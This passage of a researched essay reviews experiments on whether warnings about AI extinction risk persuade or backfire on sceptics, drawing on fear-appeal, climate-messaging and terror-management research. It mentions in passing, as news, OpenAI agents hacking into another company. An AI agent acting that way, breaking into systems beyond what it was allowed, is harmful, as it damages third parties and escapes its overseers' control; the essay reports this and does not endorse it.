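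An experiment that compared only these two messages couldn't test the theory properly, because they differ in content as well as forcefulness. A better one would add "you must accept that extinction is possible" and "a pause may be worth considering", along with a group that saw no message. If forceful wording provokes reactance, it should persuade people less than mild wording does for both claims, and make them angrier. Comparing each message with the group that saw none would show whether any of them backfired.

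Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 7,850 across all five. If one American in ten flatly rejects the risk, researchers would have to screen nearly 80,000 people to find that many.

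## Do frightening messages drive doubters away?

A warning that doesn't tell people what to do can still put them off if the danger it describes is too frightening to think about. Psychologists have argued for seventy years about fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade by describing a serious threat. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) describes some practitioners as confident that fear persuades and others as adamant that it is counterproductive. The dispute matters to advocates who warn about AI because few fear appeals describe a bigger threat than human extinction.

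### From tooth decay to a theory of denial

The idea that too much fear is self-defeating goes back to a study of school lectures on dental hygiene. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) divided 200 first-year high school students into four groups of 50. Three groups heard lectures that gave the same advice about brushing but differed in how frightening they were. The mildest lecture made 18 references to the unpleasant consequences of neglecting one's teeth, and the strongest made 71. The control group heard a lecture about the human eye. A week later, the researchers asked the students about their dental habits again.

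| Lecture | Students who moved towards the advice, minus those who moved away |
|---|---|
| Mild | 36% |
| Moderate | 22% |
| Strong | 8% |
| About the eye (control) | 0% |

Janis and Feshbach thought the strongest lecture had made students defensive. As Tannenbaum and colleagues describe it, people who find a message too frightening may tune it out, avoid hearing more or belittle it. Psychologists developed this idea into the curvilinear model, in which fear makes a message more persuasive up to a point and less persuasive after that.

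However, the strongest lecture didn't backfire. It persuaded students less than the mild lecture did, but it still did slightly better than the control lecture, which was about the eye. The difference from the control was only about four students, which is too few to show that the strongest lecture had any effect.

Other psychologists asked why fear sometimes persuades and sometimes doesn't. In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, builds on this idea to predict which of the two a person will choose.

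In Witte's model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe it would work and they could do it, they try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. If they feel the threat is greater than their ability to deal with it, they try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it.

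### One warning, two routes

Imagine a teacher who thinks AI might be dangerous but hasn't given it much thought. She reads an article about the OpenAI agents that hacked into another company. The writer argues that more capable systems could permanently escape human control and kill everyone. She finds this plausible, and it frightens her.

Suppose the article ends with a bill that would require independent safety tests for the most powerful models. The writer explains how the tests would catch dangerous behaviour before a model is released, and adds that calling a senator's office takes two minutes. The teacher now has something she can do that she thinks could work. She makes the call and feels better without having to change her mind about the risk.

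Now suppose the article ends by saying that the companies won't stop, governments won't make them and there are only a few years left. The teacher can't do anything about the danger, so she tries to ease her fear. She puts the article down, remembers that people have predicted the end of the world before and decides that the writer is probably trying to sell a book. If a pollster called that evening, she might give a lower estimate of the risk than if she had never seen the article.

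In Witte's model, someone who is sure that AI is hype will first judge the threat to be trivial, then feel no fear and ignore the rest of the message, so it has no effect. Fear leads to denial only in people who have begun to believe the warning. The model therefore implies that wavering people are most at risk of hardening in their doubts, whereas Nyhan and Reifler's account predicts that firm opponents will harden.

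### What 248 samples show

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is roughly three times that of the climate consensus messages that Rode and colleagues examined.

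The researchers also tested 16 predictions about when fear works better, worse or not at all. They found no circumstances in which it backfired. These are the predictions most relevant to AI warnings:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones | Not supported |
| Messages backfire if they don't mention efficacy | Not supported |
| Messages are less effective if they don't mention efficacy | Supported |
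| Messages work better when the recommended action is needed only once | Supported |
| Messages work better on audiences with more women | Supported |
| Messages work better on people who haven't yet started to change their behaviour | Not supported |
| Messages work better on people who have already started | Not supported |

The first result counts against the curvilinear model. The test of that model included only experiments with at least three levels of fear, because a moderate message in one experiment might count as mild in another. Only 21 of the 248 samples qualified, so this test is less precise than the overall average.

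The results on efficacy support a weaker version of Witte's theory. A frightening message is more persuasive when it tells people they can do something useful, but leaving that out doesn't usually make it worse than the alternative. Based on this evidence, the hopeless version of the article about AI should persuade fewer people than the version with a bill, but it shouldn't drive people away.

Individual experiments sometimes found effects in the wrong direction. In one by Bang, with 223 participants, the effect was −0.11 SD, which could easily occur by chance if the message did nothing. Beck and Davis separated people by their interest in the topic. A frightening message moved the 31 people with high interest by 1.03 SD and the 31 with low interest by −0.05 SD. These samples are tiny, but the pattern is consistent with uninterested people ignoring frightening messages.

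The average of 0.29 combines different kinds of comparison. The researchers compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw no message if the study had such a group, otherwise with people who saw a neutral message, and failing that with people who saw the least frightening message. In the last case, both messages could in principle have done worse than no message. Only 9% of the articles were unpublished, so if disappointing results tended to go unpublished, the true average is probably smaller.

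A more serious problem with applying these results to AI is that most of the experiments were about personal health and safety, such as smoking, tanning, breast cancer and bicycle helmets. Hardly anyone doubts that breast cancer exists, but people dismissive of AI risk doubt that there is a danger at all. The messages aimed to change people's attitudes towards a behaviour, their intentions or their actions, and the analysis didn't measure whether people believed in the danger.

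The finding that frightening health messages don't backfire may not apply to many AI warnings. Smokers who see a poster about lung cancer know they could stop smoking, even if the poster doesn't mention quitting. A reader who finishes a frightening article about AI may have no idea what an ordinary person could do, and so may feel more helpless than people did after seeing the health messages.

The closest the analysis came to testing dismissive people was comparing people who hadn't started to change a risky habit, including some who weren't considering it, with people who had. The effect of frightening messages didn't reliably differ between the two groups, which is mildly reassuring. But people in the first group didn't necessarily dismiss the risk, since a smoker can have no plans to quit and still accept that smoking kills.

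### Dire climate messages and a just world

Climate change is a better comparison, because many people doubt the danger itself. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argue that dire warnings about climate change threaten a belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. A disaster that harms innocent children contradicts that belief, and people can protect the belief by deciding that the disaster isn't real.

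Their first experiment had 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, answer questions about their scepticism and about whether they thought people generally get what they deserve. The students then read a news article that began with the same facts about global warming. For half of them it ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions.

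According to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, students who read a dire ending became more sceptical about global warming, particularly if they believed strongly in a just world. Students who held that belief strongly but read about solutions became less sceptical.

The second experiment tested whether belief in a just world was the cause. The researchers recruited 45 volunteers from 30 American cities through Craigslist. Half of them unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, a task meant to bring that belief to mind. All of them then watched a video in which global warming put children in danger. Afterwards, those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice were more sceptical about global warming than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

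Neither experiment had a group that received no warning. The first compared two endings, and the second showed everyone the same video. They suggest that a hopeless warning persuades just-world believers less than a hopeful one does. The evidence that a hopeless warning is worse than giving no warning is much weaker, because it consists of students' answers before and after reading, which can change for other reasons.

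The samples were also very small. If half of the 97 students believed strongly in a just world, only about 24 of them read the dire ending. With two groups of 24, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is eight times the usual effect of an op-ed. They would probably have missed a real effect of ordinary size, so the reported effect is either unusually large or partly due to chance.

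Both of the original researchers share this concern. In a 2021 preprint, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues), they and their coauthors call the 2011 studies underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and note that public opinion about the climate has shifted since. They proposed several replications with a total of 6,860 participants, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments. Since the original researchers think the finding needs so much more data, it shouldn't decide how anyone talks about AI.

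The idea is still worth testing on AI warnings. Extinction would be deeply unjust, because it would kill people who had nothing to do with AI, along with their children. If Feinberg and Willer are right, a warning that offers a solution should work better than one that doesn't among people who think the world is fair.

Evidence that fear helps in climate messages can be just as fragile. An earlier experiment found that a threatening message made young adults see more risk in climate change and feel more willing to become activists. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar sample. It didn't find the original main effects, according to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a database of replications. The message failed to persuade in the repeat,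 but that isn't evidence that it backfired.

### Is it the fear or the demand?

Frightening messages often also demand action, and the demand may annoy people more than the fear does. Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2024), in *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, varied the two separately in an online experiment. Participants read an appeal that described either a high or a low threat and called for changes either by individuals or in policy. The researchers measured reactance, support for action on climate change and willingness to discuss it.

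Appeals to individuals made people feel that their freedom was more threatened, and provoked more reactance, than appeals for new policies did. The high-threat messages frightened people more, but the researchers found no significant interaction between the level of threat and the type of appeal on any outcome. This means there was no clear evidence that asking individuals to change becomes more provocative when the message is also frightening.

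Failing to detect an interaction doesn't prove there isn't one, because detecting an interaction usually takes a much larger sample than detecting a simple difference between two groups. It also doesn't show that fear has no effect of its own. And comparing two appeals can't show whether either one backfired.

For AI, the result suggests that advocates should be careful about what they ask of their audience. A policy appeal such as "require safety tests before release" demands much less of the reader than an appeal to individuals such as "stop using chatbots", and many AI safety campaigns already make policy appeals. But some policies, such as a pause, could affect people's own habits too.

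### A frightening text in 63 countries

The best evidence that a frightening message can push doubters away comes from a much larger climate experiment. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a bleak text about the effects of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. Participants reported their belief in climate change, their support for policies and their willingness to share climate information on social media. They could also do a tedious online task to have trees planted.

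The frightening text was the best of the 11 interventions at getting people to share information. It raised willingness to share by 12%, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But it reduced tree planting across the whole sample, and support for climate policy among people who were already sceptical about climate change. A different intervention, which emphasised that climate change affects people here and now, increased belief the most, by 2.3%.

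The drop in policy support is a backfire in the strict sense, because sceptics who read the text supported policy less than sceptics in a control group did. The researchers also identified sceptics by their beliefs about the climate, whereas Rode and colleagues sorted people by their politics.

There are still reasons for caution. With 11 interventions and 4 outcomes, there are 44 places where sceptics could appear to backfire. If none of the interventions had any real effect on them, the usual statistical standard would still produce about one false backfire:

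44 × 0.025 = 1.1

The result is also about support for policy rather than belief in climate change. A sceptic might simply feel that the text was meant to push them into supporting a tax.

In a piece for Resilience, the researchers suggest that messages of doom make people give up. Someone who thinks everything is lost may keep posting about catastrophe while doing nothing to prevent it, which fits the fall in tree planting and the rise in sharing. A simpler explanation for the fall in tree planting is that people were tired after reading a long, upsetting text and didn't feel like doing a boring task.

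Despair doesn't explain the sceptics very well, because people who doubt that the climate is changing have no reason to think all is lost. Witte's model has the same problem, since people must take a threat seriously before they need to deny it. Reactance seems more likely, because a text that tries hard to upset readers can easily look manipulative to those who don't accept its premise.

Data from the 5,167 people who read the frightening text support the view that fear itself doesn't drive people away. *Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries*, a preprint, compares their emotions before and after reading. Fear, anger, anxiety, depression and guilt all rose. People whose negative emotions rose more also believed more strongly in climate change, supported climate policy more, were more willing to share climate information and planted more trees.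 Indifference was associated with weaker belief and less action.

These are only correlations among people who all read the same text. People who already cared about the climate would probably have been more upset by the text and more willing to act, even if the emotions made no difference. But if fear drove people to denial, we would expect the most frightened readers to be among the least supportive, and on average they weren't.

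The AI warnings that people share most online may also be the ones that work worst on doubters. A campaign that judged its videos by shares would choose the bleakest, because worried viewers pass those on. Some of the people who then saw them would be sceptics, who might have responded better to a gentler video.

Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, compared liberals and conservatives among 51,224 people from the same project. Emphasising effective collective action raised belief in climate change and support for climate policy in both groups. This gives some support to the idea that warnings should tell people what can be done, though conservatives aren't necessarily sceptics.

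### Do reminders of death make people reject extinction warnings?

The argument that extinction slogans put people on the defensive rests on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes profound anxiety and that people protect themselves from it by defending their self-esteem and worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues apply the theory to AI. They suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction risk, and that people in the AI safety community are unusual in being able to do so.

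To support this, they cite research in which reminders of death in advertising made people resist change and cling to their existing worldview. They also argue that years of prominent warnings haven't mobilised the public. But warnings can fail to mobilise people without making them more dismissive, and someone who believes a warning might have many reasons not to join a campaign. YouGov's polls also suggest that the public can engage, because Americans' concern about AI ending humanity grew after late 2024.

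Tannenbaum and colleagues tested predictions from terror management theory about fear appeals, and their data supported none of them. In 89 of their 248 samples, the message mentioned death. According to the theory, people reminded of death first try to refute the reminder and later build up their self-esteem. Mentioning death should therefore have worked better when researchers waited before measuring the effect. It should also have helped when the message recommended something that makes people feel good about themselves, such as dieting, and hurt when the message asked them to give up something that does, such as tanning.

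The theory's wider record is mixed. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) pooled 277 experiments on reminders of death and found an average correlation of 0.35 with the predicted reactions, or a difference of about 0.75 SD. That is a very large effect for a few minutes of writing about death, and averages from published experiments can be much too high if researchers tend not to publish failed ones.

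In *Many Labs 4*, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat a classic 1994 experiment in which Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Seventeen laboratories took part, with about 1,550 participants, and some laboratories consulted the original researchers about how to run the study. The effect didn't appear, with or without that advice. Defenders of the theory behind the experiment have disputed the project's decisions about which participants and laboratories to include.

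One failed replication, even a large one, can't refute a theory that rests on hundreds of experiments, but it does mean that advocates shouldn't treat the theory as settled. Nyhan and Reifler's small 2005 experiment found no support for the theory either.

Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a film that fits awkwardly with their argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though it showed mass death. They explain that nuclear war felt real to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and in many cases had lived through the Second World War. That explanation is reasonable, but it relies on familiarity, not on avoiding thoughts of death. If familiarity decides whether people engage with a deadly threat, extinction warnings may fail because AI takeover seems far-fetched. Advocates should then make the danger more concrete rather than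 avoid mentioning death. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own message test, the theme of children did well, and people in focus groups associated it with teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

The theory predicts that people will defend the worldview they already have. Even if that is right, it doesn't clearly follow that they will reject warnings about AI. An engineer who believes technology makes life better might defend that belief by calling a warning hype, but a reader who has always thought technology companies put profit before people could defend that view by accepting the warning.

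## How do warnings about AI change public opinion?

Evidence about vaccines, smoking and the climate can only suggest how people will react to warnings about AI. Researchers have also tested messages about AI directly, and on average people who read or watch a warning become a little more worried. But only some of these studies had a comparison group that saw no message, and most report results for the public as a whole rather than for people who already thought AI risk was hype.

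### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test of extinction warnings, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. For all three, they preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

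The first experiment, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. After the first experiment, the researchers realised this question might mix up how probable a problem is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

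The table shows how the answers of people who read the catastrophe headlines differed from those of people who read none.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
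| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they corrected their results for the number of tests. Only three of the effects in the table are statistically significant after the correction. These are the two on AI's ability to cause catastrophe, measured from 1 to 5, and the February effect on its ability to cause immediate harms.

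The results are reported in scale points, so converting them to standard deviations requires a guess about how much answers varied. If the SD on the five-point question was about 1.2, the headlines raised belief in AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by a little over 0.2 SD, about twice what Coppock considers usual for an op-ed. On the ten-point scale, the increase was a smaller share of the range and was no longer significant after the correction. The effect is therefore fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain.

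Because there was a control group, this is good evidence that headlines like these do not backfire on average. But the headlines were mild. They reported a danger in the tone of a newspaper and, according to reactance theory, gave readers little to resist. Five angry posts demanding a pause might have a different effect.

Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is also different from expecting one. The article's main text doesn't estimate how the catastrophe headlines affected how likely readers thought a catastrophe was within ten years. A reader might have concluded from the headlines that AI is more powerful than they had thought, but remained confident that engineers will keep it under control. That would still be a change of mind for people who dismiss the risk because they think AI is too weak to be dangerous.

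The averages also don show how dismissive people reacted. The average rating could have risen by 0.25 points even if it fell by 0.5 points among the one person in ten who flatly rejects AI risk, as long as it rose by about 0.33 points among everyone else. The article doesn't separate people by what they thought of AI beforehand, and doing so would have been difficult even in the June experiment. If its 4,800 participants were divided equally among the four groups, each group would contain about 120 people who flatly reject the risk, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.36 SD or more.

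Reactance theory suggests that warnings are more likely to backfire by reducing support for policy than by reducing belief in the danger. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI regulation in the May experiment and gave some participants the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article doesn't report those results, but focuses on whether extinction warnings distract people from other harms.

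### Does talk of extinction distract people from other harms?

The results mostly contradict the critics on that question. In February, participants who read about catastrophe became more worried about immediate harms too. The May experiment gives the critics some support, because people who read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would have less impact. But this effect fell just short of significance after the correction, and it didn't reappear in June. Weighted equally, the two experiments show an average drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance.

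People in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents worry much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. But they rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms, which is odd if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps they were thinking of something milder, or had already rated the immediate harms so highly that there was little room left on the scale to rate a catastrophe higher.

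These findings should reassure an advocate who fears that a warning about extinction will make people care less about deepfakes. They don't address Kayser-Bril's complaint that extinction talk diverted politicians. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

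### Messages about bias and energy

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, describes three online experiments with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American adults. Some participants had to keep a short message on screen for at least 30 seconds before answering questions about AI and about policies to prevent it from causing harm. The control group went straight to the questions. Researchers combined the answers into scores from 0 to 100 and compared each message group with the control group.

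That design could detect an average backfire, but the messages were about bias, not catastrophe. One compared AI to an amplifier of the prejudices already in its data. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction may find that comparison reasonable, so their reaction to it would be weak evidence of how they would react to a warning about extinction.

The publication date is also misleading. FrameWorks published the work in May 2026 but says it ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, so the first answers predate ChatGPT. (These dates are a little hard to reconcile with its statement that the surveys drew on group discussions held in August 2023.) Most participants would have known much less about AI than people do now, and barely formed opinions may be easier to change.

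The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from narratives of inevitable harm. This may be good advice, since frightening messages tend to work better when they also tell people something they can do. But the advice isn't evidence that these narratives leave people less concerned than saying nothing would.

A smaller FrameWorks study suggests how explaining AI could weaken a warning without annoying anyone. The researchers asked 250 people what AI is, then gave each one of five definitions describing it as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. About a fifth said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as a sentient being, and one of them includes the statement that AI doesn't have awareness or consciousness as humans do. Someone who pictures an AI takeover as a machine becoming conscious and turning on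 its makers might find the danger less plausible after reading that. The usual argument for extinction risk doesn't require AI to be conscious, so an advocate who uses such a definition should probably say so.

In an experiment about AI's energy use, the economist Abel Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Opinion moved in the direction of the message on both policy questions, where a backfire had seemed most likely. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. However, warnings about energy use are easier to accept than warnings about extinction, because energy use is a present problem that people can measure.

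### Stories with a victim

Other researchers have asked which kind of AI message works best. Tabi Ward led one such experiment for her honours thesis, with 1,794 participants from the United States, Britain and Australia. Ward and her colleagues wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, using a June 2023 version of ChatGPT for the first drafts. Each story had a version in which AI harmed a particular person and a version that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

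Concern rose after every story, but it rose more when the story had an individual victim. Participants found those versions more vivid, and the analysis suggests that vividness explains the difference. However, the link between vividness and concern is only a correlation, like the indirect effects in the climate research on reactance. People who were already becoming worried may have been more inclined to call the story vivid.

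The comparison between the two versions is sound because participants were randomly assigned to read one or the other. But everyone read a story, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise in concern came from reading it, or whether either version backfired.

The most compelling story, and the only hypothetical one, was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people struggle to engage with dangers that have no precedent in their own lives, but most readers have no experience of nerve agents either. Perhaps readers can engage with an unfamiliar danger if they can picture it happening to somebody. The evidence for this is a single story, which differed from the others in many ways. Human extinction is hard to present this way because it would happen to everyone, though a writer could still describe its first hour through the eyes of one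 person.

### Which harms make people want to act?

Worry doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, tested which AI harms make people willing to act. In its preregistered trial from March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and the researchers scored each harm on an index of willingness to act.

| Harm | Score out of 100 |
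|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These are four of the harms tested. Of all the harms, environmental damage scored highest and extinction lowest. The index probably measures each harm against the others, since the top score was exactly 100. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that extinction was one seventh as persuasive as environmental damage.

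In a funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab argues that AI safety has a "mobilization gap", in which most people say they are concerned but few join campaigns or protests. The group planned experiments with eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction. It planned to measure both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition.

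The proposal doesn't mention a group that would read about no harm at all. Without one, a score of 14 could mean that reading about extinction made people slightly more willing to act, made no difference, or made some of them less willing. The score also averages people who already feared AI with people who think the fear is silly. Sceptics may have lowered the average, or reading about extinction may have left believers feeling helpless, and these problems would need different remedies.

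By the end of the trial, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, because signing takes a little effort. But some people would have signed anyway. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, a large majority of Americans supported independent safety standards without being given anything to read first, and the British public may be just as ready to sign.

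Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The target of the anger may explain why this differs from research on reactance, in which angry people are harder to persuade. Someone angry at a company for polluting their town has a reason to sign a petition, while someone angry at a writer for lecturing them has a reason to stop reading. Researchers can't distinguish between the two if they ask only how angry people feel. The result is also only a correlation, and people who were already angry about AI may have been more likely to sign regardless of what they read.

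News affected what people said in the trial. Many more participants wrote angrily about children's safety in the week when outrage peaked over Grok, a chatbot that was producing sexualised images of real people. A ranking of harms can therefore go out of date quickly. If researchers repeated the trial now, after OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, extinction might score higher.

### Why last place isn't a backfire

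Extinction also came last among the messages that Trippenbach and colleagues tested in an October 2025 survey of Americans. Jobs came first, which seems to conflict with the results of Social Change Lab's trial. But the survey didn't include environmental damage, and people can find a message the most compelling without wanting to act on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat of job losses with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

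The method behind the American ranking, called maximum difference scaling, gives fairly precise results. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 60 messages in all, four at a time. Since there were 18 different messages, each of them appeared about

1,063 × 60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,500 times

Forcing people to choose also avoids a common problem with rating scales, where some people give everything a high score. Extinction is unlikely to have ranked last just because of who happened to see it.

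But the method throws away the one piece of information needed to detect a backfire. A standard model of such choices gives each message *i* an appeal, uᵢ, and predicts how often a respondent will pick it as the most compelling of the four on screen:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) ÷ [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + exp(u₃) + exp(u₄)]

If every message became less appealing by the same amount, *c*, each term would shrink by the same factor, exp(−c). These factors would cancel, so respondents would make the same choices. The survey can therefore measure the gaps between messages, but not whether any message has a positive or negative effect compared with seeing nothing.

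This example makes the generous assumption that a message's appeal matches its effect on the reader's concern. The effects below are invented and use a seven-point scale. All three rows would produce the same ranking with the same gaps.

| Possible situation | Jobs | Children | Weapons | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message persuades | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Only extinction backfires | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
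| Every message backfires | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The first row is the most plausible of the three because, in Hoes and Gilardi's study, catastrophe headlines raised concern compared with no headlines. The ranking itself gives no reason to prefer that row.

People may also be wrong about which messages would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a field test of climate messages on 350,000 people. When asked what would motivate them, people chose gentle, polite messages, but urgent messages that told people what to do got more engagement on social media. Shreedhar, one of the researchers, concludes that "Asking nicely backfires", but here too the comparison is between messages, so the polite ones may still have done better than no message. Engagement also isn't agreement, and the bleak climate text that people were most willing to share reduced sceptics'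 support for policy.

Trippenbach and colleagues somewhat overstate their result. Their abstract says extinction was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it came fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Averages can also hide disagreement within a theme. Without one badly received message, the mental health theme scored zero, because people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst. Extinction messages could similarly motivate some people strongly despite the theme's low score.

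They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that fear of death, or the other psychological barriers they describe, makes people resist AI warnings, and they call for controlled studies. The ranking does support their practical advice, since a campaign with room for only one message and no particular audience would probably do better to talk about jobs or children. But the ranking is much weaker evidence that a campaign already talking about jobs should never mention extinction.

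Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which show what people do rather than what they say they would do. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when CAIS published its statement, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot set off a surge. The warnings evidently led few people to look for more information, but someone can become more worried, or more dismissive, without searching Google.

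### Before and after a video

The most dramatic numbers come from a study without a control group. *Paper Summary* (2023) describes research by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of existential risks. She ran ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants recruited through Prolific. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI. The material included a CNN video with Stephen Hawking, a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings and a 500-word explanation from Vox.

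The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Estimates rose 4.8 percentage points more after videos than after articles, and 4.3 points more among women than among men. Georgiadis also asked people to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. Depending on the material, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list or added it.

An average rise of 6.8 points could mean that everyone became slightly more worried. The average would also have risen by 6.8 points if 50 of the 500 participants had raised their estimates by 68 points and the rest hadn't changed theirs. Many people have never put a number on the risk of extinction, so a few extreme answers wouldn't be surprising.

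The study was poorly suited to detecting backfire. When someone lowered their estimate, Georgiadis recorded "no effect" on awareness, the same as for people who hadn't changed theirs. A commenter on the summary pointed out that this hides negative effects. Georgiadis replied that the full paper also compares average estimates, which include the decreases. That helps, but increases and decreases can still cancel out in an average. For the least effective material, 37 of the 50 participants neither moved AI up their list nor added it, and some of them may have moved it down.

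Without a control group, even a count of the decreases would be hard to interpret, because nobody could tell a video's effect from the ordinary changes in people's answers over time.

The sample may also have been easy to persuade. Another commenter noted that people on Prolific are more liberal and educated than the public, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The political skew may matter less than it would today, because in 2023 liberals were not much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. But in Georgiadis's results, people with a bachelor's degree changed their views more than people with other levels of education.

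### How long does the worry last?

None of these studies reports following people after the survey in which they saw the message. Georgiadis notes that she didn't examine how long the effect lasted, and relies on other research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist. If the same is true of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, their 0.25-point increase on a five-point scale would shrink to about 0.12 points, which few surveys would be large enough to detect.

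A warning's effect could reverse instead of fading. A reader might accept the warning at first, then hear a friend or a favourite commentator ridicule it and end up more dismissive than before. An experiment that ends after ten minutes would count this reader as persuaded. Guess and Coppock found no such delayed backlash to messages about gun control and the minimum wage, but none of these AI studies included a later follow-up to check for it.

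Short experiments also prevent people from ignoring the message, which is their most common defence. Participants are paid to look at five headlines about catastrophe that a sceptic at home would scroll past. The real effect of a campaign on dismissive people may be closer to zero than these averages, because so few of them will read or watch it.

### Pressure to please the researcher

Participants often use clues in a study to work out what it is about, then give the answer they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call these clues "demand characteristics". Someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone, in a study for an organisation that worries about this, may raise their estimate of the risk out of politeness, without being any more worried.

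Before-and-after designs are especially vulnerable because asking the same question twice gives the purpose away. The participant also remembers their first answer, so they know which second answer would look like progress. Georgiadis's result of 6.8 points might consist of any of these combinations, among many others:

| Persuasion | Drift and second thoughts | Politeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
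| +5.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +6.8 |
| +1.0 | +1.8 | +4.0 | +6.8 |
| −1.0 | +1.8 | +6.0 | +6.8 |

In the last row, the video backfired, but the study's results would still have looked like a success. That scenario isn't very likely, given what Hoes and Gilardi found, but a before-and-after study can't rule it out. The survey of the Harvard audience has the same weakness.

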